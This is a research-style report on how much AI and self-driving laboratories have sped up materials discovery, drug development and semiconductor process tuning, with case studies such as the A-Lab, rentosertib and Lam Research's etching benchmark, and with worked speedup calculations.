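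The A-Lab team originally reported running 21 experiments a day for 17 days and making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, according to Chemistry World (2024). Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious doubts about the analysis, then worked through the results with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

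They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes:

| Error | Compounds affected |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, when a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Model fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| Analysis uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

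The most common error arises because the calculations assume that different metals, such as magnesium and nickel, occupy separate, regular positions in a crystal. This makes the crystal's energy much easier to calculate, but in many real crystals the metals share the same positions at random. The database therefore listed an ordered compound as new when chemists had known its disordered version for decades. Five of the A-Lab's products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. In one of them, tin and antimony share positions, and the two elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the measurement could hardly distinguish order from disorder.

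The critics also objected to calling a sample a success when only half of it was the target compound. Solid-state chemists normally want a nearly pure sample, because they cannot reliably measure the composition of one compound in a mixture.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with extra data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of automation, but not of its claims about new materials.

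In their *Author Correction* (2026), published more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. The peer-reviewed re-analysis confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

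The critics largely won the argument about novelty. The re-analysis supports most of the A-Lab's identifications, but it counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The robots may well have made most of the compositions they were asked for without making a new material.

In the corrected figures, only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. Thirty of the 36 successful compounds came from recipes that imitated the literature, and the other six needed the learning loop. Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Researchers made two more of the targets by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, standard steps that the software did not include.

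The A-Lab made about two target compounds a day, which is impressive throughput, but nobody gave the same 57 targets to human chemists, so its acceleration factor (AF) relative to people can't be calculated. The slowest step turned out to be establishing what it had made, as 17 days of experiments led to more than two years of argument over the results.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

The A-Lab chose its targets based partly on evidence from Google DeepMind's GNoME, which predicts whether a crystal will be stable. In November 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones, and called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* reported that researchers who examined a subset had yet to find any strikingly novel compounds in it. They found that many of the compositions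 had already known structures, and argued that DeepMind should have called its predictions compounds instead of materials (The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading*). Many chemists use "material" only for a compound with a demonstrated use.

Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by late 2023, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. This is good evidence that GNoME can recognise stable crystals, but these 736 are only about 0.2% of the 380,000. A later review, *From prediction to realization*, describes the same gap for AI predictions generally. Millions of stable structures have been predicted, but only several hundred have been made. Predictions already far outnumbered experiments, so a hundredfold increase in predictions would do little to speed up product development.

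### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led GNoME and worked on the A-Lab paper, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT. The company wants to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Its founders argue that a model cannot learn to do this from the internet, because researchers seldom publish failed experiments and often leave out important details. Periodic's laboratory makes powders much as the A-Lab does, and records both failures and successes.

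In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets X-ray patterns, the task that the A-Lab's software had done badly. The company says that Neon outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark the company built, but nobody else had reported the result by October, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese-language article. Fedus said that even a small automated laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could understand. AI may therefore save more time by interpreting experiments than by choosing them, at least in laboratories where robots already do the physical work.

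Periodic reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry by March 2026. But *Periodic Labs*, a June profile by Contrary Research, attributed the company's rising valuation to this early business and not to any demonstrated scientific breakthrough.

Its larger competitor Lila Sciences works on biology and chemistry as well as materials. Around the time of its March 2025 funding round, it announced new materials for capturing carbon dioxide and a catalyst for making hydrogen without iridium, a very scarce metal. One of its executives told Latitude Media, in *This superintelligence platform just raised $200m in seed funding*, that it was not yet clear whether the catalyst or what the model learned by finding it would be more valuable. In May 2026, a CNBC profile that Lila Sciences (2026) republished still described the company's achievements as "early proof of concept".

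Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States used a self-driving laboratory to steer LED-like light 2.2 times as effectively, on average, as they had before, with a method they had not considered (Sandia Lab News). Their own earlier work is a more demanding baseline than random search. However, the result measures performance, so it does not show how much time the laboratory saved.

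Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests AI models on a problem closer to chipmaking. The models search for insulating materials that conduct heat well, which would help cool stacked chips. All seven models found new candidates that were stable in calculations, and the best model found an average of four per run. Only one candidate across all the models had a plausible synthesis route. The models belong to an earlier generation than GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may be better at working out how to make the materials they propose.

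The laboratories themselves also need to become more flexible. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) attribute the modest impact of the first self-driving laboratories to narrow scope, equipment that does not work together easily, and rules that people had to write by hand. Governments are still paying for more of these laboratories. SLAC (2026), another US national laboratory, announced in October that it would lead a Department of Energy project on the autonomous discovery of catalysts.

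### From a new material to a product

Bringing a new material to market typically takes 10 to 20 years, according to Physics Magazine. Much of that time comes after someone has made the first good sample.

The A-Lab produces several grams at a time, enough to test in a small device. A factory may need tonnes, and a recipe that works in a small crucible can fail in a large furnace, where heat takes longer to reach the middle of the batch. The manufacturer also has to remove impurities. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target material made up at least half of the sample, while chip factories control some contaminants to parts per billion. The manufacturer then has to find suppliers, build or adapt equipment, and persuade customers to qualify a product that contains the new material.

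Durability tests are especially hard to shorten. If a battery has to survive 3,000 charges and a laboratory can charge it three times a day, the full test takes 1,000 days. In one of the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, algorithms needed as few as one-fifth as many tests as random search to find a long-lasting battery. That saves batteries and test equipment, but each test still takes just as long unless a model can predict the result from the first few hundred charges.

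Lila's own example illustrates how much a product needs besides research. In *AI is not going to solve all the problems* (2026), the company writes that Shell's Pearl plant in Qatar, which turns natural gas into liquid fuel, took 40 years and $19 billion to pay back. Lila suggests that autonomous experiments could cut research cycles from decades to months. But finding a better catalyst in a month would not have sped up construction of the plant, which contains 300,000 tons of pipe and steel and has 24 reactors with 29,000 tubes each.

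If the whole path takes 15 years and discovery takes three of them, making discovery six times as fast saves two and a half years, for an end-to-end speedup of 1.2 times. Instant discovery would give a speedup of only 1.25 times.

As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a material first discovered by a self-driving laboratory reaching routine industrial use. No known product has come from GNoME either. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that no new material seems to have come out of it. Companies may be using some such materials secretly, but sellers of these laboratories would have good reason to advertise a success.

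The lack of products is weaker evidence than it looks because the field is young. The first self-driving laboratory for materials research dates from about 2016. Materials usually take 10 to 20 years to get from discovery to market, so one discovered in 2016 would arrive between 2026 and 2036, and one discovered in 2023 between 2033 and 2043. The lack of products does count against any claim that these laboratories have already cut the whole process to two or three years, since materials discovered in 2023 would then be in use by now.

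Self-driving laboratories could save more time if manufacturers also used them after discovery. Tuning a production process is also a search over settings, even when the material is not new. In one study in the review, researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune an open-air process for making solar-cell films. After 85 experiments, the method had found four times as many high-performing films as evenly spread samples had. In the 15-year example, if process tuning accounts for another four and a half years and also becomes six times as fast, the path shrinks to 8.75 years, a speedup of 1.7. Toolmakers and their customers do a great deal of this tuning, and Lam Research has tested algorithms against its own engineers on it.

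## Choosing better drug candidates before clinical trials

Later testing takes up most of the time between finding a drug and using it routinely, as it does with new materials. The evidence on drugs is better because companies test them in staged trials with dated results, and a regulator rules on each one. AI companies have been testing drugs in human trials since 2020. They have often found candidates much faster than usual, but there is little sign so far that the trials have become shorter.

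### From biological target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes the target's activity, then adjust it until the body absorbs it well, tolerates it and does not clear it too quickly. The best version becomes the preclinical candidate. The company tests it further in cells and animals, then asks a regulator for permission to give it to people.

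| Stage | Main question | People | Typical time | Share that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and preclinical work | Is the molecule promising and safe enough to try in people? | None | 5–6 years | – |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
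| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
| Review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | None | About a year | About 90% |

The time for the first stage comes from ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). The figures for the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Pass rates vary between sources. The trade association BIO followed drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% passed Phase 1, 29% Phase 2 and 58% Phase 3. Both sets of figures imply that fewer than one in ten drugs entering Phase 1 reaches the market.

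ITIF puts the average time from Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. The trials and review add up to only about eight years, even at the long end of the FDA's ranges. Companies probably spend much of the remaining time between trials, analysing results, raising money and agreeing the next trial with regulators.

Drug developers mostly use AI before trials start. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) describes a group of AI-enabled programmes at small companies. Most used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and fewer still to choose which disease or patients to treat. If discovery and preclinical work take 5.5 years of a 16-year development process, making them three times as fast would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast, and making them instantaneous would make it 1.5 times as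 fast.

### How AI chose a target and designed a drug

The best-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Software proposed both the drug's biological target and the molecule itself.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team used software to find a drug target. They gave the software measurements of gene activity in patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grants and trial records. Several algorithms each ranked genes by how likely they were to drive the disease. The team combined the rankings and kept only fairly new targets that a small molecule could reach, and an enzyme called TNIK came first.

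A second program used the known structure of TNIK to generate molecules that would fit the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Early versions bound TNIK strongly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team did more rounds of design. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its projects typically make and test 60 to 200 molecules each. As in self-driving laboratories, the software mainly reduces the number of experiments needed.

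### Rentosertib's timetable

Most of the drug's history can be dated from Insilico's announcements. The first date below is an estimate, counted back 18 months from the candidate's announcement.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a target begins | About August 2019 | – |
| Preclinical candidate announced | February 2021 | 18 |
| First dose in a person | November 2021 | 9 |
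| First patient in Phase 2a | June 2023 | 19 |
| First Phase 2a results | November 2024 | 17 |
| Phase 3 trial announced | July 2026 | 20 |

AI saved time in the first of these intervals, which Insilico Medicine says took 18 months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises readers to treat that figure with caution. The company says this work traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, gives 3 to 5 years, so the saving is between 1 and 3.5 years, depending on the baseline.

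The next 65 months look much more conventional. Phase 1 tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers, with a separate trial in China. Phase 2a, a small first test in patients, enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and gave them a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. Treatment lasted only 12 weeks, but 17 months passed between the first patient and the first results. Recruiting patients and analysing the data presumably took most of that time.

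The results were encouraging but uncertain. The trial's primary measure was safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Over 12 weeks, this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose as a single dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. With about 18 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Seven patients, four of whom were also taking an approved IPF drug, stopped treatment because of liver problems. In the high-dose group, 67% of patients completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo.

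Insilico plans to give the drug or a placebo to 320 patients for 52 weeks in Phase 3. At the end of July 2026, the trial registry listed the study as not yet recruiting, with an estimated start on 30 August. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient's treatment another year, and analysis and review 16 months, approval would come around the end of 2029, a little over ten years after the search for a target began. Without AI, the process would have taken one to three and a half years longer, so the end-to-end speedup would be 1.1 to 1.3 times.

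Insilico could also save a year or more for a reason that has little to do with AI. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, it is skipping Phase 2b in China, the larger trial that would normally test the drug's effect and dose before Phase 3. The company will therefore enter its most expensive trial with evidence from only 71 patients.

### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

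Rentosertib is well known because it has done well, but faster research does not always produce a usable drug. DSP-1181 is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Exscientia, a British company, and its Japanese partner Sumitomo reported that exploratory research on it took less than 12 months instead of about 4.5 years. Phase 1 began in January 2020, and two years later Sumitomo disclosed that it had dropped the drug.

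*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the first broad analysis, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, well above the historical average. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. The Phase 1 figure is based on 21 successes among 24 molecules by December 2023, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97%, a range that just includes the FDA's figure of 70% for all drugs.

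The Phase 2 figure is even less certain. The data firm PitchBook also puts the success rate of AI-focused companies at 40%, compared with 29% for the whole industry. But BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes that these companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

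Roland reports more recent figures from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. Over the latest three years, AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a Phase 1 success rate of 75%, substantially above that of other programmes at similar companies. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. This is evidence that AI companies weren't simply pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, because more of those drugs should then have failed in Phase 2. IQVIA checked AI's involvement in each programme instead of relying on companies' descriptions, which makes the comparison more trustworthy but also smaller.

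AI may not be the only reason for the high Phase 1 rates. Many of these programmes aim at known targets, whose safety risks researchers already understand. A small company whose value depends on one or two drugs also has a strong incentive to continue after a mediocre result, and studies that define success as moving to the next phase would count that drug as a success.

Few AI-enabled drugs have got far enough in trials to show whether AI helps choose better candidates. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counts 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. The share that had completed Phase 2 is not a success rate, because many of the other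 drugs were still in trials. The total also depends on what qualifies as AI-enabled, and another tracker lists more than 173 programmes.

According to the same abstract, companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase 1 trial. They spend part of that time building software and laboratories that later projects can reuse. Money and good models do not guarantee a quick start. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. It had planned to start human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. By the end of July 2026, it had not named a candidate.

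As of November 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda that has been through Phase 3 trials, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would be good evidence that computational design can produce a useful drug, but weaker evidence about newer generative AI.

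### Why early tests matter more than the number of candidates

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), by Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley, explains why finding more drug candidates may help little. It treats drug discovery as a series of choices based on imperfect tests. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between a candidate's score and how well the candidate would work in patients. Scannell and Bosley found that raising this correlation by 0.1, a change many researchers would consider too small to notice, can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

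A simplified calculation gives a sense of why. Suppose that true values and test scores both follow a bell curve, and a company chooses the candidate with the highest score. The expected true value of its choice, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

V = ρ × M(N)

where ρ is the correlation and M(N) is the expected highest score among N candidates. M(N) grows very slowly, from 2.51 for 100 candidates to 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

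| Candidates tested | V when ρ = 0.4 | V when ρ = 0.5 | V when ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

Improving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps almost as much as testing ten times as many candidates. A company choosing among 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.8 does better than one choosing among 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5. *The defining question of the next decade* (2026), a guest editorial in the oncology newsletter The Cancer Letter, likewise treats the choice of which candidates to advance as more important than the number companies can generate.

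AI can improve the correlation too, but it needs data on the outcome being predicted. Chemists have measured how thousands of molecules dissolve, bind to proteins and break down in the liver. Data on whether acting on a new target cures a disease are much scarcer, because each result requires a trial in patients. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, by bearablylight, attributes 40% to 50% of failures to lack of effect in patients, about 30% to toxicity, and 10% to 15% to problems with how the body absorbs or removes the drug. If AI mainly reduces the last two kinds of failure, more drugs should pass Phase 1 and about the usual share should pass Phase 2, which is consistent with the results so far.

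Jayatunga and colleagues similarly interpret their Phase 1 result as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties. PitchBook suggests better targets may explain the result. That seems less likely, since Phase 1 mainly tests safety and a better target should raise the pass rate in Phase 2.

Failures in patients show how hard it is to predict which targets will work. BenevolentAI used a large database of biomedical relationships to choose the target for its eczema cream. The cream proved safe in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for reducing itching and inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists that treatment among the field's high-profile setbacks because it did not get beyond an early trial.

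Insilico's own test of its target-finding software illustrates the shortage of data. Ren and colleagues trained the models on information published before a certain date, then checked whether they could predict which targets would later attract the drug industry's attention. That is sensible given the available data, but a target can attract attention and still fail in patients. Rentosertib's Phase 3 result will be more informative, although one drug's result can't show how well the software works in general.

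### More approvals on the same timetable

A higher pass rate produces more drugs, but it doesn't make any of them reach approval sooner. Suppose a group of companies starts Phase 1 trials of 20 drugs a year, and each successful drug takes ten years to go from Phase 1 to approval.

| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review | Approvals per year | Years per drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
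| Before AI | 50% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 1.6 | 10 |
| Better molecules | 75% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 2.4 | 10 |
| Better molecules and targets | 75% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 4.9 | 10 |

Better molecules and targets together triple the number of approvals, which would greatly benefit patients. But this is a gain in throughput, and the first additional drug would still arrive ten years after the companies started using AI.

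Choosing better candidates could also bring a treatment for a particular disease to patients sooner, even if the successful drug's own trials are no shorter. Suppose a company tests candidates one at a time, and each failure takes four years. If a quarter of its candidates work, it can expect three failures before it starts on one that succeeds, a delay of 12 years. If half work, it can expect one failure and a delay of four years, so the treatment arrives eight years sooner on average. The gain is smaller if several companies test candidates at the same time, because patients then don't have to wait for each failure in turn.

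Industry-wide figures do not show faster development yet. Roland reports that 79 new active substances reached patients in 2025, but development times rose to match the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrolment, and the intervals between them also grew. Success rates did not change. Most of the drugs that finished in 2025 began development before AI tools were common, so these figures don't rule out an effect on drugs that companies are starting now. Delays in stages that AI has hardly touched can also hide time saved elsewhere.

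Having more candidates does not seem to have increased the number of drugs in development either. The data company Citeline thinks the industry's total has probably been fairly flat over the past few years, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

### Why trials take so long

Recruitment is slow because a trial needs patients who are at the right stage of the disease, live near a participating hospital and agree to take part. About 7 in 100,000 Americans, or roughly 23,000 people, develop IPF each year. Many are too ill for a trial, and several companies may be trying to recruit the rest.

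After that, the disease determines how long doctors must follow patients. IPF usually reduces lung function over months and years, so in a short trial doctors might mistake a temporary improvement for a lasting one. Insilico found a hint of benefit in a 12-week trial but needs 52 weeks to test whether the benefit lasts. A better molecule would shorten that time only if its effect were so large that doctors could see it much earlier.

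Companies also usually run the phases in sequence, because Phase 1 finds a safe dose for Phase 2, and Phase 2 indicates whether a large Phase 3 trial is worth paying for. This protects patients from drugs that don't work and investors from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Finally, the regulator needs time to check the evidence. The FDA can shorten this for serious diseases. In July 2026, it gave Fast Track designation to another Insilico drug, for the cancer mesothelioma. The designation allows the company to submit parts of its application early.

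### What made Covid-19 vaccines fast

The Covid-19 vaccines developed in 2020 are the best evidence against treating trial time as fixed. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the US company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine 66 days later. Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership both began Phase 3 trials on 27 July. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome was published. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years.

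The first step was fast because it built on years of earlier research. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. They knew which viral protein a vaccine should imitate and how to hold it in the right shape. Several companies had also spent a decade or more learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA. The 11-month development time, counted from January 2020, therefore leaves out much of the work.

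Companies then overlapped stages they normally run in sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech put several phases into one combined trial, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Governments and companies paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government alone had committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna by August 2020, much of which would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed.

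Phase 3 of the Pfizer trial went faster because Covid-19 infections were so common, an advantage that money and planning could not have provided. The trial had more than 43,000 participants, but its result depended on the 170 who caught Covid-19. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group and eight were in the vaccine group, which gave an efficacy of 95%. The trial reached 170 cases in less than four months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed roughly two to three years.

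AI played a small part in speeding up Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Pfizer said a machine-learning tool that checked trial data for errors saved about a month. If a vaccine normally takes ten years, that is about 1% of the total time saved.

Regulators also accepted less follow-up than usual. For emergency authorisation in December 2020, the FDA required a median of two months of data after the last dose. It fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, 19 months after the virus's genome was published. Even measured to full approval, development was several times faster than usual.

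### How much of this could other drugs copy?

Insilico could not have reproduced the high infection rate in rentosertib's trials, but it might have reproduced the overlap. Twenty months passed between the drug's first Phase 2a results and the announcement of Phase 3. If Insilico had prepared the larger trial in advance and started it four months after the results, it would have saved 16 months, about as much time as AI saved in discovery on a low to middling estimate.

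Companies rarely prepare Phase 3 early because most drugs fail Phase 2. Suppose early preparation costs $50 million, which is wasted if the drug fails. At a pass rate of 29%, about 2.4 drugs fail for every one that succeeds, so a company wastes an average of $122 million for each drug it speeds up. At a pass rate of 80%, that average falls to $12.5 million. Better predictions could therefore shorten development indirectly, by making it cheaper to overlap the stages. This is probably the most important way AI could reduce the total time, but it depends on an improvement in Phase 2 pass rates that has not yet appeared.

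Something similar already happens when researchers know that a target works. Generate:Biomedicines, a US company, used AI to engineer GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. It went from Phase 1 data on 96 patients to two Phase 3 trials with about 1,600 patients. The first began in December 2025, and the company's chief executive said it had reached this stage within four years. An approved asthma drug, tezepelumab, already blocks the same protein, so much of the confidence needed to move quickly came from other companies' earlier trials. Carmakers that reused tested parts similarly relied on evidence from earlier vehicles.

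### AI in recruitment and trial design

AI can also speed up the trials themselves, although few people have measured by how much. One of the best studies is *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility* (Unlu and colleagues, 2025), a randomised comparison at a US hospital group. Staff recruiting for a heart-failure trial had to check the records of about 4,500 potentially suitable patients, half with help from a language model and half by hand. Over the same period, 35 patients from the AI-assisted group joined the trial, compared with 19 from the other group.

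That is a step speedup of about 1.8 for recruitment, though the numbers are small and come from one organisation. If Insilico's Phase 2a trial spent ten months recruiting, the same speedup would have saved about four and a half months, or 5% of the 83 months from the start of the target search to the Phase 3 announcement. Screening records faster would help less with a rare disease, because a hospital may have too few patients.

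AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would fare without the drug, and statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the variation between people. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of r, the required number of patients falls by a fraction of about r². With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that needed 320 patients would need 240. The European Medicines Agency accepted such a method in 2022. Needing fewer patients shortens recruitment but doesn't change the follow-up period.

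Some advocates expect much more. The ESMO Daily Reporter opinion article *Redesigning oncology clinical trials with agentic AI* predicts that such tools can effectively remove the need for large-scale recruitment. Companies first have to make their records usable. In a survey described in Bain's *How to break through pharma's innovation bottleneck with AI*, 47% of drug companies named the state of their data as a top obstacle to expanding AI beyond pilot projects, and only about 20% of clinical trial data is ever analysed. More capable AI could probably clean up much of that data itself. Removing a year of follow-up would be harder, because a regulator would have to accept an earlier measurement, such as a blood marker, in place of the patient's condition a year later. Researchers can establish that such a marker is reliable only by comparing it with long-term results from earlier trials.

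## What simulation and AI have sped up at semiconductor toolmakers

Toolmakers need wafers, microscopes and time in customers' factories to run their tests. Most of their published measurements of AI and simulation cover single tasks. The best record of how long a whole new machine takes to develop is the history of EUV lithography, which mostly predates modern AI.

### Three kinds of project

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. Chipmakers use lithography, etching and deposition machines, as well as inspection machines that measure the results and look for defects. Many etching and deposition steps use a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles.

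The smallest projects develop a new recipe (a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature) for an existing machine. Engineers typically run about a hundred experiments to find one. An upgrade gives an existing type of machine a better part, such as a stronger light source, and takes years. The largest projects develop a machine based on a new principle and can take decades.

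*The limits of innovation* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that ASML introduces a new platform, the basis for a generation of machines, about every 10 to 15 years and expects the next one in the early 2030s. Not every platform uses a new principle. Maarten Voncken, a director in ASML's research organisation, told van der Ceelen that about 99% of innovation consists of small steps. AI that helps only with recipes and upgrades could therefore be very useful to a toolmaker, even if it did little to bring forward the next big change.

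The three kinds of project also depend on one another. A chipmaker can't use a new etching machine until someone has found recipes for it, so slow recipe development can delay the machine.

### Lam Research's etching game

Lam Research makes etching and deposition machines, and its engineers must show chipmakers that the machines can produce what a new chip needs. There are trillions of possible recipes, and each experiment costs more than $1,000. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply than Lam's engineers.

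They turned the problem into a computer game in which players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings, and a simulator returned six measurements, such as the hole's width and the etching speed, along with a cross-sectional picture of the hole. A player won when all six measurements met the target. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success (about one in 33,000).

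The players were six engineers with doctorates and three people with no relevant experience. Three of the engineers had more than seven years' experience and three had less than one. The engineers made quick progress at first, during rough tuning, but then struggled to get all six measurements right at once during fine-tuning. They changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

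The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, the method most self-driving laboratories use. The researchers ran each version 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and no information about plasmas. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped most of the others when their cost reached $105,000, but let one continue, and it needed $739,000 to finish.

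Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's early results and a narrower range for each setting, and the engineer no longer had any control. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000.

| Player | Cost to reach the target |
| --- | --- |
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone, in the one run allowed to continue | $739,000 |
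| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm (median) | $52,000 |

The results depended heavily on when the engineer handed over to the algorithm. At the earliest of the five handover points, none of the algorithms beat the engineer in more than 43% of attempts. At the later points, the engineer had already spent money on fine tuning, which the algorithm did better. The narrower ranges also helped by making a random recipe about 90 times as likely to hit the target.

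This is good evidence that the two kinds of player have different strengths, but the halved cost probably overstates the saving somewhat, because the researchers identified the best handover point after seeing the results. However, Kanarik said that a fairly wide range of handover points would still have saved money (interview in Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, 2023). The benchmark was also a single attempt by one engineer, although that engineer was the best of the six.

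The simulator is a larger limitation. The team adjusted it until it reproduced real etching results qualitatively, and chose a virtual game partly to avoid the uncontrolled variation between wafers, machines and measurements that engineers have to cope with in a factory. On the other hand, the algorithms started with no information about etching. A current language model has been trained on much of the published research on plasmas and might be able to do some of the rough tuning itself, which the 2023 study did not test.

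### From cost to calendar time

The study measured cost in a simulator, and nobody timed the same work in a laboratory or factory. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that halving the cost might roughly halve the time, because engineers would run about half as many experiments. Whether the time would fall that much depends on how the experiments are grouped.

The engineers submitted an average of four recipes per batch, and each batch cost $5,000, so $105,000 pays for 21 batches, or 84 recipes. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each. If an engineer spends $30,000 before handing over to an algorithm, that pays for 6 batches, or 24 recipes. Another $22,000 then pays for 11 more recipes, which brings the total to 35 recipes for $52,000.

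| | Engineer alone | Engineer, then algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $105,000 | $52,000 |
| Recipes | 84 | 35 |
| Batches | 21 | 17 |
| Time if each recipe takes half a day | 42 days | 17.5 days |
| Time if each batch takes five days | 105 days | 85 days |

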